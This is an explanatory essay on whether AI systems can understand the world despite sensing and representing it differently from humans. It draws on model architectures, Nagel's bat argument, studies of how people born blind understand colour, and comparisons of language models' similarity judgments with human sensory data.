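# Judging whether AI systems understand when their senses and internal representations differ from ours

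## The question and the argument to be tested

People judge whether someone understands a thing mostly by what they say about it and what they do. Many now judge AI systems the same way. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether this method works for AI systems, because these systems take in the world and process it differently from people. For example, a person sees light from a red patch and says "red". A text model receives the seven characters #FF0000, the web code for pure red, and answers "red". An image model receives a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers (255 for red, 0 for green, 0 for blue), and also answers "red".

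The three answers match, but it is much less clear whether they express the same understanding, or any understanding, and whether the person could find out. The code and the pixel contain the same three numbers, since FF is 255 in base 16. But a model that has only ever received text can connect the code with the word "red" only because other text already connected them.

### What today's models take in

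A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list) and replaces each token with its number in the list. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models that anyone can download, whose list has about 262,000 entries. Their tokenizer splits digits apart, so the four zeros in #FF0000 become four separate tokens. The model then replaces each token's number with a vector, a long row of numbers whose values come from training.

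The model also converts pictures and sound into vectors. The 12-billion-parameter version, Gemma 4 12B, cuts a picture into patches of 48 by 48 pixels, each a list of 6,912 colour values. It multiplies that list by a large table of trained numbers to produce a vector of the same length as the ones for text, then adds a marker for the patch's position in the picture. It cuts sound into chunks of 40 milliseconds, each a list of 640 readings of the sound wave, and converts those in the same way. The text, picture and sound vectors then form one sequence. Most other models of this kind first pass the raw picture or sound through a separate trained network, called an encoder, before it reaches the language model.

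The leading commercial models also work in patches. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes squares of 32 by 32 pixels. Anthropic's *Vision* guide, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, describes squares of 28 by 28, so a photograph 1,000 pixels on each side becomes 1,296 "visual tokens". Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* says the model can combine inputs including spreadsheets, charts, audio and video in one request. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, Gemini 4 Live can follow a live camera feed and speak when the scene changes, and Aira, a company that connects blind people with human interpreters over video, is testing a prototype that announces new details as they enter the frame.

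The claim that AI has no senses may be true of a model that takes only text, but it is too crude for other models. They are better described as having some sensory channels and lacking others, and the channels they have are unreliable in unexpected ways. OpenAI warns that its models may misread upside-down text, struggle to tell solid from dotted lines in a graph, and have trouble locating the pieces on a chessboard. A person also has other channels, such as touch, taste, smell, balance, hunger and pain.

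The model computes its answer from the input by doing arithmetic in layers, of which Gemma 4 12B has 48. Each layer takes the vectors from the layer below, mixes in information from elsewhere in the sequence, and outputs new vectors. The numbers in these intermediate vectors are the model's activations. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. A pattern of activations that stands for something, such as redness or Paris, is a representation.

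Gemma 4 12B has no encoder, so it can show what a model does with raw input. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, ran 1,000 recorded utterances through it several times, changing only the accompanying text and picture. They then compared the activations for the speech, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The score stayed well above 0.9 through layer 12 and fell gradually after that. The score for pictures followed much the same curve when the accompanying text changed. The first quarter of the model therefore processes sound and pictures almost in isolation, and only the later layers combine them with the rest of the input. Nobody designed this division, which emerged in training, and it varies between models. In Inkling-Small, which also has no encoders, the activations for speech hardly changed with context until the last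 layer. Such early layers do part of the job of a sense organ, though calling them an ear or an eye would assume part of what is in dispute.

### Understanding, aboutness and three kinds of overlap

"Understanding" here means grasping how things are connected well enough to explain, predict and act on them in new cases. Its core is the old commonsense idea of seeing how things hang together, which is also the starting point of *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of real measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes $d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. If understanding consists in test performance, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. If performance is only evidence of understanding, EQUATION may well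 understand them better, because it contains the relation between time and distance and LOOK-UP does not. EQUATION can also make a prediction for a time missing from the table, which LOOK-UP cannot, so it comes out ahead on the definition above. The example is more useful, though, for showing the difference between what understanding *is* and what merely indicates it, because the main argument depends on that distinction.

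Intentionality is the property of being about something, and is unrelated to acting on purpose. The thought that it will rain is about rain, whereas a puddle is not about anything. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. As the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* retells the case, most people would deny that the ant has made a picture of Churchill, since it knows nothing of him. The content of a word, thought or internal state is what it is about or what it means, and philosophers have rival theories of what gives a state its content. Something can have intentionality without understanding anything. A fuel gauge, for example, is about the level in the tank, at least in a thin sense. But it is hard to see how anything could understand rain without having some state that is about rain.

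"How much do humans and AI systems share?" runs together three questions, and the answers can come apart.

Sensory overlap is the extent to which two systems take in the same features of the world, or can recover them in another way. A bat that finds a wall by echo and a person who sees it overlap because both can tell where the wall is. Two systems can have sensory overlap but little else in common. Suppose a person and an image model go through the same thousand photographs, and the model sorts them by some regularity of texture that no person would notice or could name. They have taken in nearly the same pixels, but they group the photographs differently, and the person cannot say what the model's groups stand for. Real models are closer to people than this, but they still differ in how they group images. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024)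 compared image models with human judgments of which pictures are alike, and found that extra training aimed at human-like judgments often improved the match substantially.

Representational overlap is how far two systems group and relate things in the same way internally. Researchers often call it representational alignment, which *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) describes as agreement between the representations of two learning agents. They usually compare similarity structures, the patterns of which items each system treats as more or less alike. Text models can do surprisingly well on this comparison. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) reported that GPT models' similarity ratings for pairs of colours and pairs of pitches reproduced the human colour wheel and pitch spiral. A text model can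 thus place red next to orange and far from green, but it cannot find out whether the apple on the table is red unless somebody types it in. Shared structure alone also doesn't show what each point represents. If an evenly spaced colour wheel loses its labels and is rotated by a third of a turn, all the distances stay the same, so an interpreter who had only the distances could not tell which point was red.

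Interpretive overlap is how far one system can correctly say what another means, believes or aims at. Chess players regularly interpret chess programs this way. A player sees that the program is trying to trap her queen and moves the queen away, even though the program has no eyes and evaluates positions with numbers that resemble nothing in her head. Interpretive overlap can also be greater in one direction than the other. For example, a model that has absorbed a lot of human writing might interpret people better than they interpret it.

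### The argument

With these terms the worry about AI understanding fits into three premises.

1. People judge whether a system understands by interpreting what it says and does.
2. Interpreting what a system says and does requires sharing enough senses, representations, concepts or way of life with it.
3. Humans and AI systems share too little of these.

People draw two different conclusions from the fact that an AI system's senses and internal representations differ from ours. The evidential conclusion is that humans cannot tell whether the system understands. The constitutive conclusion is that it does not understand.

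The first premise is close to common practice, and even negative judgments of AI tend to rely on it. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, told the Gazette that he and his colleagues had trained a model on directions around Manhattan. Its routes were accurate 99% of the time, but the street map the researchers assembled from its output included invented roads and diagonal streets cutting across the grid. The evidence against the model's understanding of Manhattan, like the evidence for it, came from its output. The premise is weak because researchers can also study more than behaviour. They can record every activation in a model they have access to, which nobody can do with a human brain.

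*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) comes closest to stating the other two premises together. It applies Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him, with "even greater force" to language models, on the grounds that a model stands outside the shared practices that give human words their meaning. But it also accepts that people can understand a model's *output* perfectly well within their own practices. Similarly, an English speaker understands "it's raining" from a parrot, but she may not be able to work out what, if anything, the parrot meant by it. The second premise has to be about working out what the speaker meant.

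The argument also requires "enough" and "too little" to refer to the same amount. The second premise is most plausible when the required amount is small, such as some common objects to talk about or some agreement on what resembles what. The third is most plausible when the standard is high, such as a human body and a human childhood. If we read the second premise by the low standard and the third by the high one, both are believable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The third premise also covers obstacles that differ greatly in seriousness. An idea that people would never have come up with, but can follow once someone shows it to them, is a minor obstacle to interpretation, while a concept that human minds cannot represent at all would be a serious one. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) rightly distinguishes the two.

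### Why not being able to tell is not enough

If all three premises hold, the evidential conclusion follows, given that people have no other way of judging, but the constitutive one does not. For example, the clay tablets found at Knossos and Pylos were about sheep, wool and oil even before Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B in 1952, when no living person could read them.

A person can move from one of the two conclusions to the other, but cannot comfortably hold both. Someone with good grounds for believing that AI systems do not understand can tell whether they understand, which the evidential conclusion rules out.

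The constitutive conclusion needs a further premise, and there are two obvious candidates. One is that understanding consists in being interpretable by humans, so a system that humans cannot interpret has no understanding for them to miss. In its simplest form, this premise implies that the Linear B scribes meant nothing by what they wrote until the script was deciphered in 1952. A defender will reply that understanding requires only that people could interpret the system, given time and effort. That version is more sensible, but it makes the third premise harder to defend, because the premise must now be that humans and AI systems share too little for interpretation ever to succeed.

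The other candidate is that the shared things are themselves part of understanding. The Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen makes roughly this claim in the Gazette. She says that someone who says "It's raining" normally knows the feel of rain on the skin, and that understanding requires being "kind of embedded in the world", which ChatGPT is not. If she is right, the argument no longer needs its first two premises, about how people judge and what interpretation requires, because lacking the right senses or way of life is enough to rule out understanding.

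Several recent papers resist that step. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats the move from "no body" to "no access to meaning" as the mirror image of anthropomorphism, which credits a non-human system with human traits it lacks. It finds that models have substantial working understanding in limited domains, but grants that they lack what human-like, experiential understanding would need. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects to a related inference, that a model lacks an ability altogether if it fails a task that people pass. This inference is valid only if abilities are all-or-nothing, and they vary by degree even among people. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report internal organisation that could support a kind of understanding, although it relies on many dissimilar mechanisms running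 in parallel, which they count as a departure from human thought. None of this proves that any AI system understands anything, but it does mean that difference from humans cannot establish the constitutive conclusion without a separate argument for the extra premise.

| Part of the argument | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| Premise 1: people judge by interpreting behaviour | Reading beliefs and goals from a system's internal activity |
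| Premise 2: interpretation requires enough in common | Understanding a creature whose senses differ from ours; What interpreting a speaker requires |
| Premise 3: humans and AI systems share too little | How much of human perception AI systems recover; Whether humans and AI systems form the same internal representations; Concepts that AI systems may have and humans lack |
| The extra premise of the constitutive version | Whether a system without human senses can think about the world; Likeness to humans as a test of understanding |
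| The two conclusions | What overlap can and cannot show about understanding |

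## Understanding a creature whose senses differ from ours

People can explain what a tick is doing even though its senses differ from ours. A tick that feeds on mammals can be blind and deaf. After mating, the female climbs to the tip of a twig, guided by her skin's general sensitivity to light, and waits. Mammals' skin glands give off butyric acid, and when she smells it, she drops. If she lands on something warm, she has found her prey. She then looks for a hairless patch, burrows in and drinks.

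In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), the biologist Jakob von Uexküll used this tick to introduce the idea of an *Umwelt*, German for "environment". An animal's Umwelt is the world as defined by its own senses and actions. It is a closed unit made up of a perception world, which contains everything the animal perceives, and an effect world, which contains everything it brings about. The tick's Umwelt includes the smell, the warmth and the bare skin, and the dropping, searching and burrowing that they set off. It doesn't include the colour of the deer or the song of the birds in the bush. A hiker on the same path has both in her Umwelt, but she probably won't notice the butyric acid.

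Someone who knows the tick's three cues can predict what it will do in untried cases. For example, it should drop onto a cloth soaked in butyric acid but not start to feed if the cloth is cold. The prediction doesn't depend on how butyric acid smells to a tick, which von Uexküll deliberately did not try to answer. He compared the tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake, and said he was not interested in how the raisins taste to the gourmet. People can use chemistry and a thermometer to detect the features that the tick senses, so what they can detect still overlaps with what it can. The tick is an easy case because it has only a few cues and a fixed sequence of responses, and nobody has to work out what it believes.

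### Nagel's bat

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel took up the question that von Uexküll had left alone. Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, argued that people cannot know what a bat's experience is like. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A creature has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself.
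2. Bats have experience.
3. Most bats perceive the world mainly by echolocation, which works unlike any human sense, and there is no reason to think it feels like anything a person can experience or imagine.
4. People can imagine only what they can put together from their own experience.
5. So people cannot know what it is like for a bat to be a bat.

Nagel assumes the second premise without arguing for it. He chose bats because they are mammals, and most readers accept that mammals have experience but are less sure about wasps and flounders. On the third premise, he explains that a bat's brain compares the bat's rapid, high-pitched shrieks with their echoes. This gives the bat roughly as much detail about distance, size, shape, motion and texture as sight gives a person. "Unlike any human sense" is slightly too strong, since some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and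 listening for the echo, but they get far less information this way than a bat does.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Nagel tries to imagine having webbed arms and poor eyesight, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. He learns only what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat does. Adding to his experience, subtracting from it or modifying it doesn't help, because he is still working with human experience.

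Nagel used the bat to argue that the physical theories of his time left experience out. Facts about experience involve a point of view, by which he means a type that many individuals can share, not one private to a single individual. One person can often say correctly what another is feeling because the two are similar enough to take up each other's point of view. This works less well the more they differ. Physical science makes progress by moving away from particular points of view. A Martian scientist without sight could still understand lightning, because lightning is more than the way it looks. But it is hard to say what would be left of a bat's experience without the bat's point of view. Nagel left open whether physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states, is true, but he thought nobody yet understood how it could be.

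Nagel's denial is therefore quite narrow. He accepts that people can describe bat sonar as a form of three-dimensional forward perception, and can reasonably believe that bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger. He also sees no comparable obstacle to learning how a bat's brain works. Nothing in the essay implies that a zoologist couldn't record a bat's calls, notice that they speed up as it approaches a moth, and predict where it will turn.

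Nagel also separates experience from what he calls intentional states, which include beliefs and desires. He says that people could ascribe such states to a robot that behaved like a person but experienced nothing. If he is right, a complete account of what a creature believes and wants could still omit what its experience is like. Our not knowing what it is like to be a bat would then not be evidence that we don't know what the bat wants. The essay does not claim that we cannot interpret creatures with foreign senses, although some people cite it to show this.

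In the preface to a fiftieth-anniversary edition, Nagel (2024) says that science should expand to cover subjective experience, and rejects some readers' interpretation that he puts consciousness beyond its reach. He also recalls long conversations in 1973 and 1974 with Donald Griffin, the zoologist who discovered echolocation in bats. These conversations persuaded Griffin that animal consciousness was a neglected subject, and he wrote a book that helped make it respectable.

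### Dennett, Akins and Nagel's likely answer

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that outside observers could discover every interesting or theoretically important feature of a bat's experience. Echolocation has a short range, for example, so a bat's sonar cannot present it with a distant line of trees. Enough such findings would give a detailed account of how the world appears to a bat.

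Akins (1993), in *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, uses neuroscience to make a bolder objection to Nagel, who had said that moving towards objectivity takes us further from the real nature of experience. Akins argues that studying the bat's brain objectively takes us closer to the real nature of the bat's experience, and could even reveal that a bat has no point of view at all.

Nagel could accept Dennett's example without changing his view, because the range of bat sonar is part of the schematic knowledge he already allows. A Martian could also learn the range of human eyesight and still not know what red looks like. Nagel uses Martians to make this point himself. They would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing more to being human than the general types of mental state they could ascribe to us, and we know this because we know what it is like to be us.

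Nagel would probably reply to Akins that the bat was only an example. If bats turned out to have no point of view, he could make the same argument with another species, or with two people, since he thinks the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth is also inaccessible to him. "Point of view" also has more than one meaning here. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn’t Human-Like?* (2026), suggests that even a plant has a point of view on the world, possibly without feeling anything.

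The central disagreement is whether a complete description of what a creature can tell apart and what it is disposed to do would leave out anything about its experience. Nagel thinks it would, and Dennett thinks it would not. The dispute is still open, but both sides agree that people can find out what bats perceive and why they act as they do, and interpreting a bat requires no more than that. Akins is right that research can change our view of what there is to imagine, a point that Nagel's essay tends to obscure.

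Nagel ended with a proposal that brings him somewhat closer to his critics' position. He proposed an objective phenomenology, a description of experience that creatures unable to have the experience could still understand. He suggested it might begin with concepts for explaining to a person blind from birth what it is like to see. He expected the attempt to reach a limit eventually, but thought it could convey much more of the structure of seeing than people can now.

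### What people born blind know about colour and appearance

John Locke was more pessimistic. *Aligning sensations* (2026) quotes his description of a studious blind man who announced that he finally understood what scarlet was. The man said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought nobody could do better with words alone. He reasoned that a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow but suppose that "yellow" referred to their texture.

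Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has tested what people born blind know about how animals look. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and with another 35 sighted people online. Participants read the animals' names, in Braille if they were blind and in print if they were sighted. They ranked animals by size and by height, picked the odd one out by shape, and chose whether each animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur. They also sorted 30 animals into piles, once each by shape, skin texture and colour.

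The sorting task shows which animals each group considers similar. For every pair of animals, the researchers recorded a 1 if a participant put both in the same pile and a 0 if not. They averaged these scores within each group, then correlated the groups' averages. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two patterns matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

The researchers also measured how easily sighted people could put each kind of likeness into words, by asking them to describe their piles. They used Simpson's diversity index,

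$$D=\frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{N(N-1)},$$

where $N$ is the total number of words that participants gave and $n_i$ is how often they gave word $i$. $D$ is the chance that two words drawn at random from the answers are the same, so a high value means that people describe the thing briefly and in the same way.

| Sorting by | Blind group with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group | Ease of description ($D$) |
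|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed closely on the animals' shape. Their group patterns for texture also matched well, though individual blind participants differed more from the sighted. The two groups agreed much less on colour. Sighted people consistently sorted the animals into white, pink, black, grey, brown and yellow piles, but blind people did not.

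The size rankings also show both agreement and difference. The average rankings of the two groups were nearly identical, and most participants in both groups (15 of the 20 blind and 19 of the 20 sighted) judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos. But individual blind participants agreed with the online group's ranking only 50% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the sighted participants in the laboratory. Only the sighted participants consistently judged bears to be larger than cows.

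Kim and colleagues favour the explanation that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, rather than remember what sighted people tell them. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird, and that birds have wings and feathers, can work out roughly what a robin looks like. This works much less well for colour, because very different animals, such as polar bears, swans and sheep, can all be white. Blind participants did best on shape and worst on colour, even though shape was the hardest to describe and colour the easiest. If they mostly remembered descriptions, they should have done best on colour.

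The mistakes fit this explanation. When asked for the odd one out among a wolf, a gorilla and a bear, 70% of sighted participants chose the wolf, going by shape, while 63% of blind participants chose the gorilla, which is the odd one out by kind. Half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 55% said that sharks have scales, as most fish do. Most sighted participants said that sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so blind participants who inferred the answer did better than sighted participants who relied on appearance.

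The case against testimony is weaker than the case for inference, because it rests on the assumption that people talk about animals' colours about as much as the rest of their appearance. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) challenged this assumption in a letter, using a large collection of film and television subtitles to check what can be learned about animals' typical colours from sighted people's language. They argued that description and inference depend on each other, and that neither comes first in how blind people learn. That seems right, since a person has to hear that robins are birds before she can infer that they have feathers. Animals may also be an unusually hard case. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) compared blind and sighted people's gestures and descriptions for several kinds of things, and found the largest differences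 for animals.

The group's next study moved from what colour things are to why they have those colours. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people on 54 objects. These included natural things, such as strawberries, man-made things whose colour serves a purpose, such as stop signs, and man-made things whose colour does not, such as books. The groups differed a lot on what colour things are. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that only half the blind participants said bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones.

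The participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups gave high ratings to two strawberries and two stop signs, and lower ratings to two books. As a check, the researchers also asked how likely two people were to use an object for the same thing. Both groups rated man-made objects higher than natural ones on this question, so they were not giving natural objects high ratings on every question.

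A further experiment ruled out the possibility that participants were only remembering what they had heard about objects' colours. They imagined exploring a remote island and finding made-up objects, such as a green gem called an "Enly" that the islanders use for power. No participant could have heard what colour Enlys usually are, but blind and sighted people's ratings still followed nearly the same pattern as for real objects.

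Blind and sighted participants also explained objects' colours in similar ways. For natural objects, about a third of each group said the object just is that colour, and a similar number described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For objects like stop signs, about half of each group appealed to convention and a quarter to visibility. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes blind participants who got the colour wrong but still gave a sensible reason for it, such as that polar bears are black to absorb heat.

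Bedny concludes the opposite of Locke. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), she says that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts about it. The blind participants have what psychologists call an intuitive theory, an everyday grasp of what causes what, and they use it to work out colours that nobody has described to them.

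A later experiment from the same laboratory supports this. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various man-made objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Both groups gave more colours to the objects that benefit from being colourful, and their estimates closely followed other people's ratings of how useful colour was to the object (correlations of 0.82 for the blind and 0.84 for the sighted). But their reasons differed. A sighted participant said that the fairy tale books at home are colourful, while a blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. Blind people still rely on testimony when they have nothing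 to infer a colour from. Most know that American school buses are yellow, and Hauptman and colleagues point out that they can only have learned this by being told.

### What a missing sense blocks

None of these experiments tested whether blind people know what red looks like, so they are not evidence for or against Nagel's claim. People who lack a sense also cannot recognise things by it, and gaining the sense later does not immediately fix this. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a blind person who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would know which was which just by looking if she suddenly gained sight. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes five children, aged 8 to 17, who began to see after treatment. They could tell objects apart by sight, but at first they could not match them to the objects they knew by touch.

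Facts that can't be inferred from other facts, such as the colour of a banana, are harder to learn without the relevant sense, and they seem to matter less to people who learn them that way. Earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite found that blind people who knew the colours of common objects still gave colour less weight than sighted people did when judging how similar the objects were. But people born blind can explain why things have their colours and predict the colours of new things about as well as sighted people can, and both abilities are central to understanding.

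The studies also show that people can interpret others whose senses differ from their own. In 2021 four coders classified the participants' explanations by type without knowing who had given them, and the same categories worked for both groups. Sighted researchers could also understand why a blind person would pick the gorilla or paint a polar bear black, and could tell that she was mistaken about the bear, without sharing her senses.

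So a shared sense is not necessary for interpretation, and the second premise fails if "enough in common" means having the same senses. The premise may still hold if the phrase means something else. The blind participants lacked one sense but shared nearly everything else with the researchers, including their language, their culture and the rest of a human body, with its sense of touch. Biologists can predict the behavior of ticks and bats, which share much less with people, but they don't have to interpret words to do so.

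## How much of human perception AI systems recover

People born blind can explain and predict colours they have never seen, because sighted people talk about them. A language model that takes only text is in this position with every sense, since its training text came from people who can see, hear and taste. The third premise of the main argument is that humans and AI systems share too little for interpretation, and researchers have tested it for the senses in two ways. Some measure how much information a model has about how things look, sound and taste to people. Others give a model pictures and check whether it can recognise what is in them.

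### Comparing two tables of similarities

Researchers can ask both a person and a model how similar red is to orange, even though no one can directly compare the person's red with the model's. They ask this about every pair of items in a set, put each system's answers in a table, and correlate the two tables. They don't have to know what either system experiences, or whether the model experiences anything.

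Four colours make six pairs. These ratings are invented, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical):

| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Red and green | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Red and blue | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Orange and green | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Orange and blue | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Green and blue | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation,

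$$r=\frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2\,\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}},$$

where $h_i$ and $m_i$ are the person's and the model's ratings of pair $i$, and $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ are their average ratings, here 0.4 and 0.5. Both rate red and orange 0.4 above their own average, so that pair adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to the top of the fraction. The six pairs together add up to 0.33. The bottom comes to 0.34, so $r$ is 0.97. The model gives higher ratings overall, but this doesn't lower the score, because the formula compares each rating only with the same system's average. The score depends on which pairs each system treats as more alike than others.

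People also disagree with one another, so a model's score means little without a measure of how well people agree. To get one, researchers often split the human participants into two halves and correlate the halves' average ratings. If the halves correlate at only 0.5, a model that correlates with people at 0.5 has done about as well as can be expected.

### Six kinds of perception through text

Raja Marjieh and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. The models received every item only as text, with colours given as web codes such as #A020F0 for a purple. Each prompt described the task, gave three example pairs with real human ratings, and ended with a new pair for the model to rate. The researchers collected ten ratings of each pair from each model and averaged them.

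For loudness and taste, the human data recorded how often people mistook one item for another. The researchers turned these mistakes into similarities with the formula

$$s_{xy}=\sqrt{\frac{p_{xy}\,p_{yx}}{p_{xx}\,p_{yy}}},$$

where $p_{xy}$ is how often people took $x$ for $y$, and $p_{xx}$ is how often they recognised $x$ correctly. Two flavours count as similar if people often confuse them and seldom get either one right.

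| | What people compared | Best model's correlation with people | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones across two octaves | 0.92 (GPT-4) | 0.90 |
| Colour | 14 colours of the spectrum | 0.89 (GPT-4) | – |
| Loudness | 8 tones between 71.1 and 74.6 decibels | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) | – |
| Consonants | 16 recorded speech sounds | 0.57 (GPT-4) | 0.46 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, including sugar and quinine | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) | – |
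| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) | – |

GPT-4 did as well on consonants as anyone could expect. Its score was lower than for colour, but people agreed with one another even less about consonants. There is no figure for human agreement on taste or timbre (the quality that distinguishes an oboe from a violin), so the low scores for these could mean either that text conveys little about them or that the human data are noisy.

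The models' pitch ratings also matched Western listeners' tendency to hear two notes an octave apart as unusually similar, although one has twice the frequency of the other. Their similarity ratings fell as the notes moved further apart, then rose sharply at exactly one octave. A system that treated frequencies as plain numbers would not show this rise, since middle C (262 hertz) is much closer to the D above it (294 hertz) than to the next C (523 hertz).

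In a second test, the researchers gave the models codes for 330 colours and asked them to choose a name for each from a list of 15. They ran the test in English and Russian, and compared the answers with those of 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers who saw the colours on a screen. Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*), and GPT-4 made the same distinction in Russian. It mostly used *siniy* for 18 of the colours and *goluboy* for 33, while the Russian speakers mostly used them for 29 and 26. The codes were the same in both languages, so the difference between GPT-4's English and Russian answers must have come from what it had learned about how speakers of each language use colour words.

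GPT-4 matched people less closely when naming colours than when rating them. In English, turquoise was its main choice for 46 colours, compared with 15 for the human participants. Its overall agreement with people was 0.59 in English and 0.54 in Russian on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means two systems sort items into identical groups and about 0 means they agree only by chance. The English speakers' answers agreed with those from an earlier laboratory study at about 0.75, even though the two studies used somewhat different methods.

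### Where text conveys less

Another group asked about words instead of colours and sounds, and got less favourable results. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings with two collections of human ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant or exciting they are, how big a thing they refer to, and how easy that thing is to imagine. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses: sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception, the sense of the body's inner state. They also rated how much they experience it by acting with each of five parts of the body, such as the hand and arm or the foot and leg. The two collections share 4,442 words.

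The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro from Google. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), covers only the two OpenAI models but gives simple summary figures. GPT-4's median correlation with people was 0.77 for the seven qualities in the Glasgow Norms and 0.57 for the eleven senses and body parts. GPT-3.5's medians were 0.64 and 0.35. Both models closely matched people's ratings of how pleasant a word is, with correlations of 0.90 or more, but their correlations were only 0.58 and 0.38 for how much people experience things with their feet and legs.

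The 2025 version also allows for disagreement among people by testing, for each model and quality, whether the model resembles an individual person less than one person resembles another. In 16 of the 28 comparisons on the Glasgow qualities (four models on seven qualities), the researchers found no evidence that the model was less similar. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement.

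GPT-4 produced all six of those matches for the senses and movement. It matched people on four of the six senses: sight, touch, taste and interoception, but not hearing or smell, according to the 2023 version. The title's claim that models do not recover sensory features is therefore too strong for GPT-4, the best of the four models. The result for movement is better supported, since even GPT-4 matched people on only two of the five body parts.

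Xu and colleagues also built similarity tables. They represented each word by its ratings on all six senses, so "pasta" could be closer to "noodles" than to "roses" even though pasta and roses both have a distinctive smell. They did the same for the body parts and for the Glasgow qualities. For the OpenAI models, the match with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the Glasgow qualities, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement. Whether text conveys the senses badly therefore depends a good deal on which model is tested, but all four models did badly on movement.

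Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weakness on movement. People may seldom put their movements into words, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, point to another possible explanation, which is that people agree less with one another about movement. They asked people to rate 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each, because a wooden table and a data table involve the body very differently. On average, one person's ratings correlated with everyone else's at about 0.64 for the senses but under 0.5 for movement. GPT-4's correlations with people ranged from 0.45 to 0.75 and were also weaker for movement. Low agreement among people limits how closely a model can match their ratings. But this explains only part of the gap, since GPT-4 fell short on three body parts even when Xu and colleagues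 compared it with the agreement between individual people.

Training on images may help. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on images as well as text, improved most over GPT-3.5 on the qualities most closely linked to sight. Its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for sight itself, and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy a thing is to imagine. Across all 18 qualities, how closely a quality was linked to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved. The figure was 26% for Google's pair of models, of which only Gemini was trained on images.

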